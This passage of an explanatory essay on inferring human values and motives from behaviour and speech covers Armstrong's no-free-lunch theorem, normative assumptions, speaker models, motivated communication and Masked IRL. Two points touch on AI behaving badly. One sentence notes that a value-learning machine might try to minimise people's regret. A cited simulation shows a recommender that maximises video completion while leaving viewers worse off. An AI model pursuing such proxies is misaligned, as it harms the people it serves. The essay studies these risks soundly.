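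This ignorance could lead a helper to choose badly. Suppose the helper must choose between two acts, one worth 1 to the clerk and the other −1, without knowing which is which. Picking either act risks doing 2 units worse than the better choice. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, half the maximum, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to long sequences of decisions. Whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

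### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The anti-rational clerk seems like the kind of contrived explanation this rule should eliminate.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose we have the program for the simplest pair that fits the clerk. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces the clerk's policy. For each pair in the table, another short instruction turns that policy into the pair. For the rational clerk, this instruction gives a reward of 1 to whatever the clerk does and 0 to anything else, then has the planner pick the action with the highest reward. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take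 200, each pair in the table takes at most 1,000,200 bits. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

This proof requires a programming language that can express such instructions briefly. Someone could design a language in which a single 0 stands for the true pair, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude this one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not avoid the problem either.

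Occam's razor misleads only if the true pair is also more complex than these three. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. A true description of human planning would have to include every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. The description would have to explain why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

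These are good reasons to think that the true planner and reward function are complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might combine a planner and a reward function much like the true ones.

The problem of opposites does not depend on this conjecture. Reversing both parts of the true pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and hardly changes the length of the program, since seeking the lowest score takes no more code than seeking the highest. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to think that a clerk wants money and gets it, rather than that the clerk wants to be poor and keeps failing.

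Simple explanations that treat every act as wanted can also do harm. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that recommends videos to viewers who have both preferences and weaknesses, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. When the service knew both and picked the video each viewer was most likely to finish, viewers finished about 77 percent of the videos but would have been better off doing something else. When it picked the video each viewer would like best, they finished only about 46 percent but were better off for watching. Anyone who used viewing figures to measure what people want would therefore choose the first method, even though it left viewers worse off.

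### Letting regret break the tie

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. They cannot do this from behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. Their term for these, *normative assumptions*, refers to assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, not to social norms.

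In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong uses anchoring to show how such assumptions work. Almost everyone thinks it is a mistake to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Offering less because the seller was insulting seems less like a mistake, and it seems perfectly reasonable if the exchange is being broadcast to the world. Something other than the product affects the offer in each case, but people think that insults and public humiliation, unlike random numbers, should matter to a buyer.

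Armstrong's first candidate for a useful normative assumption, in *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), was that people's expressions of regret accurately reflect what they want. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Let α be how much more they value the sword than the iPhone. Let x be how much they want to say "happy" rather than "unhappy" after getting the sword, and y the same after getting the iPhone. What they say then requires

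x ≥ 0 ≥ y for a rational planner, and x ≤ 0 ≤ y for an anti-rational one

Neither condition mentions α, because the person did not choose the gift. This leaves four possibilities:

| Planner | Prefers the sword (α > 0) | Prefers the iPhone (α < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Wants to tell the truth and does | Wants to lie and does |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Wants to lie but tells the truth by mistake | Wants to tell the truth but lies by mistake |

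Assuming that the statement is accurate rules out the right-hand column. The person prefers the sword, but may still be a hopelessly incompetent liar.

The person's actions can help resolve the remaining ambiguity. Suppose they can act to make getting the sword more likely. If they try to get it and later say they are happy with it, they seem to be rational. If they try to avoid it and later say the same thing, they seem to be anti-rational. Someone could be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about speaking, but such a planner is more complicated. So once the observer trusts the person's statements, a preference for simplicity becomes useful again, especially if the person's words and actions agree over many trials.

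The same method applies to a clerk who keeps the money when no one is watching and later says, "I shouldn't have kept it." One explanation is that the clerk values honesty, gave in to temptation and regrets it. Another is that the clerk values money and now wants to look good. If both explanations predict exactly the same words and acts, an observer who starts by giving the first a probability of 0.5 has no reason to change it. If the observer also assumes that nine in ten such expressions of regret are accurate, that assumption alone raises the probability to 0.9.

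Armstrong also notes that people usually infer what someone wants from their regret about an outcome, but that regret about a decision, such as "Why didn't I stop to think?", suggests a fault in the planner. A clerk who regrets taking the money only after losing the job may just regret getting caught.

### Lies, leading questions and conflicting answers

Armstrong did not think expressed regret is always accurate. For example, someone who has just opened a present from a beloved but formal relative may claim to like it whatever it is. One commenter pointed out that a person who regretted every choice would reveal nothing about their preferences. Armstrong also warned that a machine relying on this assumption alone might try to minimise regret.

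Answers to direct questions cover far more of what people value, but they have similar weaknesses. Nobody expects people to be completely honest about their values in a courtroom or a political debate. In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong suggested training a program to recognize lies about facts and then using it on statements about values. This assumes that people show the same signs when they lie about their values as when they lie about facts.

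A commenter objected that many people who claim values they lack sincerely believe what they say. The research on self-serving bias supports this objection. The highly paid participants in the study by Amasino, Pace and van der Weele seem to have believed their convenient opinions, so a lie detector would not have caught them lying.

Some answers depend on the question that came before. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), Armstrong cites a 1950 survey of Americans about press freedom:

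| Order of questions | Communist journalists may report freely from the US | American journalists may report freely from the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

Support for communist journalists doubled when people were first asked about their own country's journalists. Perhaps people who had just claimed a freedom for their own side felt fairness required them to grant it to the other. If so, the first question reminded them of a norm they might otherwise have ignored. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer showed these people's true values, because many of them had no settled view. Assuming that people's answers are accurate does not help when they have no definite value to report.

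Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. In *Why we need a theory of human values* (2018), Armstrong compares what people say, choose and regret to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Thermometers, barometers and wind gauges always agree there, so it hardly matters which one the residents use. When it rains for the first time, the instruments give conflicting readings, and their past agreement does not show which to trust. People have a good sense of when someone's words are unreliable, but nobody has turned it into an explicit rule, and people disagree about difficult cases.

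### Speech is also behaviour

The most serious objection to Armstrong's proposal comes from his own theorem. A policy includes everything an agent does, including what it says. The indifferent clerk could say "I value honesty" out of habit, just as they return money on camera out of habit. Adding people's statements to the evidence therefore makes the policy longer but does not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, accepts that the ambiguity would remain even for a machine that had read everything people have written about their values. The machine could treat all of it like a dishonest politician's speech, as words produced for some purpose and not as information about what people want.

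Asking other people which statements are honest does not avoid the problem, because their judgements are also statements and may also be biased. Armstrong raised this objection in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* and conceded that it all comes down to people answering questions. Everything that people use to train a machine depends on human judgement, including the labels on its examples and the decision about which version works best. But some questions get more useful answers than others. He proposed first teaching a machine to recognize the emotions and life stories that people consider important, and then using these to interpret their other answers.

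By 2020, Armstrong hoped that a few reliable labels would be enough, such as people telling the machine that anchoring is a bias and that humans are at least weakly rational. If the machine generalized correctly from these labels, it could start to use novels and psychology papers as evidence of what humans want. He also described a pessimistic scenario in which biases and preferences are so entangled that the machine makes serious errors wherever people have not provided labels. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because the labels would not be enough to determine which distinction people had in mind.

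He was more confident in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018), where he called the problem impossible in theory but "doable in practice". He argued that people already make similar assumptions about one another, so a machine could learn those assumptions and apply them to anyone. A critic replied in the comments that this was no easier, because people's assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as their preferences are, and for the same reason.

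Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but thought that looking inside the agent could solve both problems. In his example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has excellent cards. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he looks confident. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of the code could tell whether she had estimated her chances of winning from her cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because those chances were good or because they were bad.

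This goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only what an agent does and says. But the observer must still assume that a part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains have no labels. The critic doubted that neuroscientists could find the relevant parts soon. A brain also contains models of other people's wants, and an observer would have to distinguish these from the person's own wants. Armstrong conceded that he had been a bit glib about neuroscience. Despite these doubts, the critic considered this the most promising approach to learning human values.

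Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong in 2020, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people often act more impatiently than they say they should. If their underlying preferences are the same in both cases, any difference must come from bias. The comparison could let an observer make fewer assumptions, but it only exposes biases that affect words and acts differently. The highly paid people who favoured others like themselves showed the same bias in their opinions and their choices, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

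### Meanings, beliefs and desires together

Philosophers faced a more general form of this problem decades earlier. An observer who hears an unknown language has to work out what the words mean as well as what the speaker believes and wants. Suppose a foreign clerk says a few words while returning excess change. The words suggest honesty if they mean "this belongs to you", but fear of the manager if they mean "the camera is on". The observer needs some idea of what the clerk believes to decide what the words mean, but the words are among the best evidence of those beliefs.

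Donald Davidson called the task *radical interpretation*. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that interpreters cannot start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so they must work out meanings and beliefs together. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis posed the problem more broadly. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means.

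Both philosophers relied on a *principle of charity*. In its crude form, the interpreter assumes that Karl believes and desires roughly what the interpreter does. Lewis preferred a version that allows for Karl's circumstances. The interpreter assumes that Karl forms beliefs from his evidence much as the interpreter would, and that he has similar basic values, except where his upbringing may have changed them. Another of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

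These principles rule out the strange clerks in the table, because an anti-rational clerk never has a good reason to act and a clerk who wants nothing does not share the interpreter's basic values. Armstrong would call the principles normative assumptions. Lewis thought that they help define what a desire is, and Armstrong similarly says that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function.

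Lewis also had a principle that what Karl is disposed to say should normally match what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires but did not see how to state it. Armstrong's assumption about regret could supply part of that principle, and it needs the same exception for deception.

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021), Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson point out that interpreters with different beliefs and desires will reach different charitable interpretations of the same person. Decision theory can derive a person's beliefs and desires from sufficiently orderly preferences, and many philosophers had hoped it would leave only one interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that existing versions either leave several open, do not apply to ordinary people, or require information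 that the interpreter cannot have.

Charity is also a risky way to find out whether someone respects a norm. An honest observer who assumes the clerk shares their values has already decided that the clerk values honesty. Lewis's more careful version is less likely to have this effect, because an observer who admits they would praise honesty to please a manager should expect the clerk to do the same.

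### From a stated norm to a motive

A stated norm is less direct evidence of motive than an expression of regret. Someone who regrets keeping money is talking about their own wants, but a clerk who says that people should return excess change is describing a standard. The clerk may describe it accurately without caring about it, like the players in the die game who lied. To infer a motive from a stated norm, an observer must assume that the speaker is reporting the standard honestly and that people usually want to follow the standards they state.

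Observers cannot derive all such assumptions from conduct, but they can use some to test others. For example, if people mostly do what they want when they are unwatched and understand their choices, then their unwatched conduct shows how far to trust their statements. The experiments in earlier sections all depend on such assumptions. Most of the dictators who tossed a coin they could rig would probably have refused one they couldn't. This looks like hypocrisy, but a perfectly anti-rational dictator who wanted to be fair would have done the same. It is reasonable to reject the second explanation, but we do so because of a general belief about people, not because of anything the experimenters measured.

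## Inferring preferences from what a speaker chose to say

Armstrong's theorem implies that nobody can learn people's values from their words without assuming something about why they say those words. Some computer scientists and psychologists write that assumption down as a model of the speaker. They treat an utterance as a choice among things the speaker could have said, which makes it evidence of what the speaker wants.

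*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The choice of flight fits a preference for JetBlue and a preference for expensive flights equally well. But the traveller mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests that the airline matters more.

### The flight-booking game

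To collect remarks like this, Lin and colleagues paired online workers as a customer and an assistant. They gave the customer a made-up reward function, eight numbers between −1 and 1 that set how much to like or dislike features such as price, airline and number of stops. In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could choose one or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20. Customers therefore did best by saying things that would help the assistant choose without asking in later rounds.

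The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some, such as "i like the flight that is $64", only identified a flight, while others listed likes and dislikes at length. Many, such as "one stop that is short", did a little of both.

The speaker model allows for both purposes:

P(u | r, M) = α · P_action(u | r, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | r)

Here u is the utterance, r is the customer's reward function, and M is the set of flights on offer. The first part describes a customer who picks the best flight and then chooses words to lead the assistant to it. The second describes a customer who states their preferences whatever flights are on offer. The weight α on the first part was set to 0.5 by Lin and colleagues, who trained neural networks on the players' utterances to estimate the probabilities.

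The listener, a computer program, uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from what the speaker said. It gives each possible reward function a probability proportional to its prior probability times P(u | r, M), then uses the result as the prior for the next round.

Suppose a traveller cares only about flying JetBlue or only about taking an expensive flight, and the listener thinks these equally likely. "The JetBlue one" and "the expensive one" identify the same flight, so a traveller who just wants to identify it says each with probability 0.5. When stating preferences, a JetBlue fan says "JetBlue" with probability 0.9, and a traveller who wants an expensive flight says it with probability 0.1. If α, the weight on identifying the flight, is 0.5, the probabilities of saying "JetBlue" become 0.7 and 0.3. Hearing "JetBlue" then raises the probability that the traveller is a JetBlue fan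 from 0.5 to 0.7. It would stay at 0.5 if α were 1 and rise to 0.9 if α were 0.

### What the speaker model adds

Lin and colleagues tested several listeners on the 91 highest-scoring games. After each round, they generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the listener picked the truly best flight using its estimate of the preferences. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

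| Listener | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumes the customer both identifies a flight and states preferences | 59.1% |
| Assumes the customer only states preferences | 57.8% |
| Assumes the customer only identifies a flight | 52.8% |
| No speaker model: turns words directly into preferences (two versions) | 53.6% and 52.7% |

Considering what else the customer might have said added four or five percentage points, and allowing for both purposes added another 1.3. The best listener did about as well as a program that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the other five.

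Customers' words helped most in the early rounds. Customers tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new choice of flight revealed something about all eight preferences. Some remarks were ambiguous. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be saying which flight they mean. Choosing the better of the two single-purpose models every time would have given 62.9 percent accuracy, so fixing α at 0.5 loses some accuracy.

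These results come from favourable conditions. The game rewarded both players for understanding each other, and the test used the pairs who had understood each other best. The researchers had also given the customers the preferences they described, so the customers had no reason to hide those preferences or make them sound better.

### Combining words with conduct

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put words and acts into one framework in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They model a person who gives a robot an order, demonstrates a task or switches the robot off as choosing from a set of options, where the probability of each option grows exponentially with the reward of what the robot will do as a result. For example, someone who says "Do not go into the water" could have told the robot to stay where it is but didn't, so the robot should not conclude that they want it to stand still. The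 kind of feedback is also informative, because a person who switches the robot off has chosen not to correct it with words.

For one act a and one utterance u, the framework gives

P(r | u, a) ∝ P(r) · P(a | r) · P(u | r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that the act and the utterance are independent once the reward function is known, meaning that among people who want the same things, those who say u are as likely to do a as those who don't. The earlier calculation that combined a clerk's statement with an unwatched return relied on the same assumption.

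When people comment on what they have just done, their words and actions are not independent given their type, as the formula assumes. In the earlier calculation, self-interested clerks returned the money unwatched with probability 0.2 and stated the rule with probability 0.3. Suppose the self-interested clerks who return the money like to boast and state the rule with probability 0.9, while those who keep it do so with probability 0.15. The overall rate for self-interested clerks is still 0.3. But among clerks who have returned the money, self-interested and norm-following clerks now state the rule equally often, so the statement doesn't help distinguish them. The probability that the clerk follows the norm is then 0.82, whereas the formula gives 0.93.

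The correct formula replaces P(u | r) with P(u | a, r), the probability of the words given both the act and the reward function. Lin and colleagues' speaker model has this form, because customers' words depend on both their preferences and the flight they have in mind. An observer also has to include anything else that affects both words and actions, such as a manager standing nearby.

### Instructions and descriptions

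In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of utterance that the flight customers often mixed. An *instruction* names an action, such as "pick the spotted red mushroom", while a *description* gives the value of something, such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2".

In the mushroom-picking game, there are nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns, and the picker chooses one from a patch of three. An instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is useful only in the 28 of 84 possible patches where that mushroom grows. A description of how valuable spotted mushrooms are helps in any patch that has both spotted and other mushrooms, and there are 63 of those, more than twice as many. The picker can also combine a description with other information. For example, a picker who learns the value of each colour and pattern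 can work out the value of a mushroom that nobody has mentioned.

Which kind is better depends on how long the listener will act alone. Sumers and colleagues assume that the speaker wants the listener to earn as much as possible over H patches:

usefulness of u = (1/H) · reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in future patches

When H is 1, only the present patch counts and instructions do best. As H grows, descriptions overtake them.

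To test this, the researchers asked people to act as guides for tourists who would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. The guides chose their advice from a menu of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The 99 guides who passed the checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and descriptions otherwise. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both.

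The researchers measured how much different listeners would earn per future patch after hearing one piece of advice. A literal listener, which followed the instruction where it could and otherwise picked at random, earned 0.79 on average. A listener that knew H and worked backwards from the speaker model earned 0.93. One that had to infer H from the advice earned 0.94, because an instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present patch and a description suggests that the speaker is thinking further ahead. The best possible average was 1.75, so the listeners still had much to learn after one piece of advice.

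### Orders and norms

"Give that customer her two dollars back" is an instruction, while "Always return excess change" is a general norm. Like an instruction, a norm names an act without giving a reason, but it also applies to many situations the speaker hasn't seen, as a description does. Sumers and colleagues define an instruction as a partial policy, one that settles what to do in some situations. By that definition, a norm is an instruction that covers a great many situations.

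A new clerk who hears the norm therefore knows what to do with the next customer, but not how much returning the money is worth. If the customer has left and postage would cost more than the excess, the norm taken literally still requires the clerk to post the money. A clerk who knew how much the manager valued customers' trust could weigh that against the postage.

A manager's choice between giving an order and stating a norm is also informative. A manager who gives only the order may be worried about this particular customer, while one who states the norm probably expects the clerk to act alone later. But a manager may also state a norm to report what the group expects, and then it reveals little about what the manager wants.

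When people praise or blame someone, they apply a norm to a particular case. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) told people that someone had received praise or blame and asked them to work out what had happened. The researchers modelled how a speaker decides whom to praise or blame, based on what the person's action caused and what the person should have done. Working backwards from the praise or blame, the model accurately predicted people's conclusions.

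### When the listener misjudges how people teach

A listener with the wrong model of the speaker can do worse than one that assumes less. Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this problem in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, using demonstrations instead of speech. A *literal* human does what is best, while a *pedagogic* human chooses acts that will teach the robot what is best. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

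In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal lowers this probability to one third, while one that assumes the human is pedagogic lowers it to zero. The second robot may be certain of something false if the human was literal, whereas the first is only less certain than it could be if the human was pedagogic.

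Milli and Dragan proved that in any task where human and robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one, because the pedagogic human adapts to it. With a literal human, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it correctly assumes that the human is literal.

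They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants simply played, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn the learner's points too. Real people do not follow either model exactly, so the theorem's assumptions might not hold here. When people simply played, the literal robot was better at working out which colours were safe. More surprisingly, it was at least as accurate when people were trying to teach.

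The pedagogic robot performed poorly with real people partly because people differ. Only 70 percent of those asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this variation reduced the robot's accuracy to about 90 percent, which explains only part of the poor performance. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's routes much better did not help.

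Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring motives. Suppose two models agree that only clerks who follow norms post excess change back to customers. Both models then infer the same motive from a clerk who does this, even if one better predicts how often it happens. The better model for inferring motives is the one that better handles behaviour shared by clerks who follow norms and clerks who don't, and that model may make worse predictions overall.

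"Literal" has a different meaning in the mushroom experiment than in Milli and Dragan's work, so the experiment does not necessarily contradict the case for literal listeners. Milli and Dragan's literal robot already infers preferences from what people do. The literal mushroom-picker infers nothing from an instruction beyond the act it names, so it has much more to gain from a speaker model. Even a listener that wrongly assumed H was always 1 or always 4 beat it, scoring 0.83 and 0.91, and most of the improvement came from instructions.

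A speaker model also matters less when the speaker leaves nothing out. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models as listeners with two partners, only one of whom expected them to infer what was left unsaid. The partner's identity affected the models' ratings only when the instructions were incomplete.

### Speakers with something to gain

All these models assume that the speaker wants the listener to learn the truth or at least to choose well. The mushroom guides were even more truthful than the model predicted. A guide who cared only about the tourists' earnings would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots were worth 2 when they were worth 1, but the guides often chose the true but less useful description. They had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so the experiment cannot show what people say when they would benefit from it.

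Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a listener who allows for the speaker's own interest. In the version that *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests, the speaker's reward is

λ · (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) · (speaker's own reward)

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruist. Suppose someone recommends a credit card that is worth 1 to the listener if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the speaker earns a bonus worth 1. For a friend with λ of 0.8, recommending a good card is worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and recommending a bad one is worth −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the friend recommends only good cards. For a stranger with λ of 0.2, the values are 1 and 0.6. The stranger gains either way, so the recommendation reveals little.

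In the first experiment, 626 Americans judged advice about credit cards, houses and medicines from speakers who varied in closeness and incentives. They trusted advice less as the incentive grew, but the drop was smaller for speakers they thought benevolent. The model closely matched average judgements, although a simple rule that subtracted the incentive from the speaker's benevolence did about as well overall.

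The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by having the speaker gain when the listener did, for example by splitting the card's bonus. Larger incentives made people trust the advice more, as the model predicted and the simple rule did not. Both experiments used imaginary situations, so participants didn't lose money if they trusted the wrong person.

A speaker's stake is not in itself a reason to discount what they say. Krupka and Weber's raters had money at stake, but they earned it by accurately reporting what others would answer. However, *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who exploited the way listeners infer a speaker's meaning.

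### A speaker who wants to look good

A clerk who praises honesty may want no particular action from the listener, only a good reputation. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a model of such a speaker. In their example, Bob asks Ann what she thought of his poem. Ann values an answer by

ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − cost

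U_inf is how well the answer informs Bob, U_soc is how good it makes him feel, and U_pres is how much it leads him to see Ann as she wants to be seen. The ω terms are the weights on these goals, and longer answers carry a larger penalty.

Bob has to infer the poem's quality and Ann's goals together. If she calls it terrible, it probably is, because kindness cannot explain that answer. If she calls it amazing, it may be excellent or she may just be trying to be kind, so he learns much less about the poem.

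The researchers asked 202 people what Ann would say about poems and other work of varying quality. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about something bad, people favoured answers like "It wasn't terrible". Only the model with all three goals reproduced this preference, and it explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best model. Self-presentation had the largest estimated weight of the three goals, from 0.44 to 0.62, whether people were told that Ann wanted to be informative, kind or both.

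The same idea applies to the clerk. Suppose that without concern for image, norm-followers endorse the rule about excess change with probability 0.9 and self-interested clerks do so with probability 0.3, and otherwise they reject it. A listener who believes this will give a clerk a 0.75 probability of following the norm after an endorsement and 0.125 after a rejection. Now let both kinds of clerk care about this impression with weight ω:

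log odds of endorsing = log odds without concern for image + ω · ln(0.75 / 0.125)

The last term multiplies the odds of endorsing by 6 when ω is 1 and by 36 when ω is 2. The last two columns show what an observer who knows ω should conclude.

| ω | Norm-followers who endorse | Self-interested clerks who endorse | Norm-following after an endorsement | Norm-following after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
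| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

As speakers care more about their image, their endorsement of a rule becomes almost useless as evidence of their motives, while a rejection, which is rare, becomes stronger evidence. An endorsement may still be good evidence of the group's norm, because speakers who want to look good have to know what their listeners approve of.

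The observer in this table reasons one step further than Bob, who accounts for Ann's kindness but not for her wish to influence what he thinks of her. Yoon and colleagues doubt that people take this extra step in ordinary politeness. An observer who does take it still needs to know ω, which endorsements alone will not reveal. Comparing people's public statements with their anonymous ones would help to estimate it.

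Recent work has extended parts of this model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits Yoon and colleagues' model to language models' answers to estimate how the language models balance the same goals. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) adds a speaker type, honest or deceptive, so the listener doesn't have to assume that the speaker is cooperative.

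Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *Taking others for granted* (2025) comes closest to the case of the self-interested clerk, although it models acts and not speech. In its model, a person who does not care about others at all but wants to seem caring should make less effort when the other person already trusts them or is unlikely to change their mind. In the experiment, 99 people decided whether to deliver an item for a computer-controlled character, and delivering it would make them late for work. They delivered it about 50 percent of the time when the character already trusted them, compared with 79 percent when its trust was moderate and 77 percent when it was low. They also delivered less often to characters whose opinions were hard to change. If speech works the same way, a clerk has less reason to praise honesty to a manager who already trusts them, so such praise would be better evidence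 of what the clerk thinks.

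## A robot arm taught by movement and instruction

A person can teach a robot by moving its arm through a task while saying what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Masked IRL* (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning), using an arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table to a person. A laptop also sits on the table. In their opening example, the teacher guides the arm around the laptop and says "Stay away".

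The path alone fits several preferences. The teacher may want the mug far from the laptop, close to the person, or both, or may just like curved paths. "Stay away" is also ambiguous on its own, since the teacher could mean the laptop, the table or the person. But the path goes close to the person, so the teacher probably means the laptop.

### Learning rewards from commands

Hwang and colleagues built on *language-conditioned reward learning*, which Fu, Korattikara and colleagues introduced in *From Language to Goals* (2019). The 2019 program learned from commands such as "go to the cup", each paired with ten demonstrations in a simulated house. It learned how rewarding each situation is, given the command, rather than which moves to make. A reward for reaching a fruit bowl applies in every house, even though the route to the bowl differs.

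In houses it had not seen before, this program completed 36.4 percent of tasks, compared with 8.5 percent for a program that learned moves directly. But the first program could plan its route with a complete map of the house. When it had to explore by trial and error, its success rate fell to 8.0 percent. A program trained on the true rewards reached only 9.2 percent that way, so the main difficulty was exploring rather than understanding the command.

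Fu and colleagues generated their commands from templates. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, instead used navigation instructions that averaged 29 words and were written by people. The writers were describing routes that someone had already chosen, so the instructions still matched the routes by design.

### Marking what matters

Hwang and colleagues also learn a single reward function for many preferences. They write it r(s | ℓ), the reward of situation s given instruction ℓ. A path's total reward R is the sum of the rewards along it, and the usual exponential model gives the path's probability:

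P(path | ℓ) ∝ exp(R(path | ℓ))

Training adjusts r until the demonstrated paths are as probable as possible. With few demonstrations, this can produce the wrong r. If the person happened to stand on the far side of the laptop every time, a reward for approaching the person would fit as well as a reward for avoiding the laptop.

To prevent this, the researchers ask a language model which parts of the situation matter for the instruction. The robot represents each situation as 19 numbers. Three give the position of its gripper, nine the gripper's rotation, three the person's position, three the laptop's, and one the height of the table. For "Stay away from the laptop", the language model should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop with a 1 and the other 13 numbers with a 0. This list of ones and zeros is called a *mask*.

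During training, the program randomly changes one number at a time and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, and the mask marks that number as irrelevant, the reward function incurs a penalty:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and the sum runs over all 19 numbers and all the situations on the path. Training then minimizes

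misfit to the demonstrated paths + λ · penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

Suppose two reward functions fit the paths equally well. One gives a point for each unit of distance from the laptop, and the other subtracts a point for each unit of distance from the person. Moving the person 0.5 units farther leaves the first reward unchanged but lowers the second by 0.5. With λ at 10, this change alone adds 5 to the second function's total, so training favours the first.

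"Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should have the same mask, so the mask doesn't indicate whether the arm should be near the laptop or far from it. The reward function has to learn the difference from the wording and the paths together. The paths also have to show how close is too close.

With a penalty, strong enough evidence from the paths can override a mistake in the mask. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward function could never depend on it.

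### Completing a vague instruction

When the teacher says only "Stay away", a language model first has to infer which object the teacher means. Hwang and colleagues give the model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, then ask what the teacher cared about. If the demonstrated path stays farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, the model should answer "Stay away from the laptop". If the demonstrated path avoids two objects, the model can return two instructions.

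They took the idea of comparing paths from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). There, a language model compares a demonstration with the path the robot would have chosen and names a feature the robot has overlooked.

The shortest path represents what a teacher with no special preference would do. The comparison therefore assumes that a detour has a purpose and that the teacher is talking about that purpose. Unlike the speaker models for flight customers and mushroom guides, it does not model why the teacher chose those words.

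### Tests in simulation

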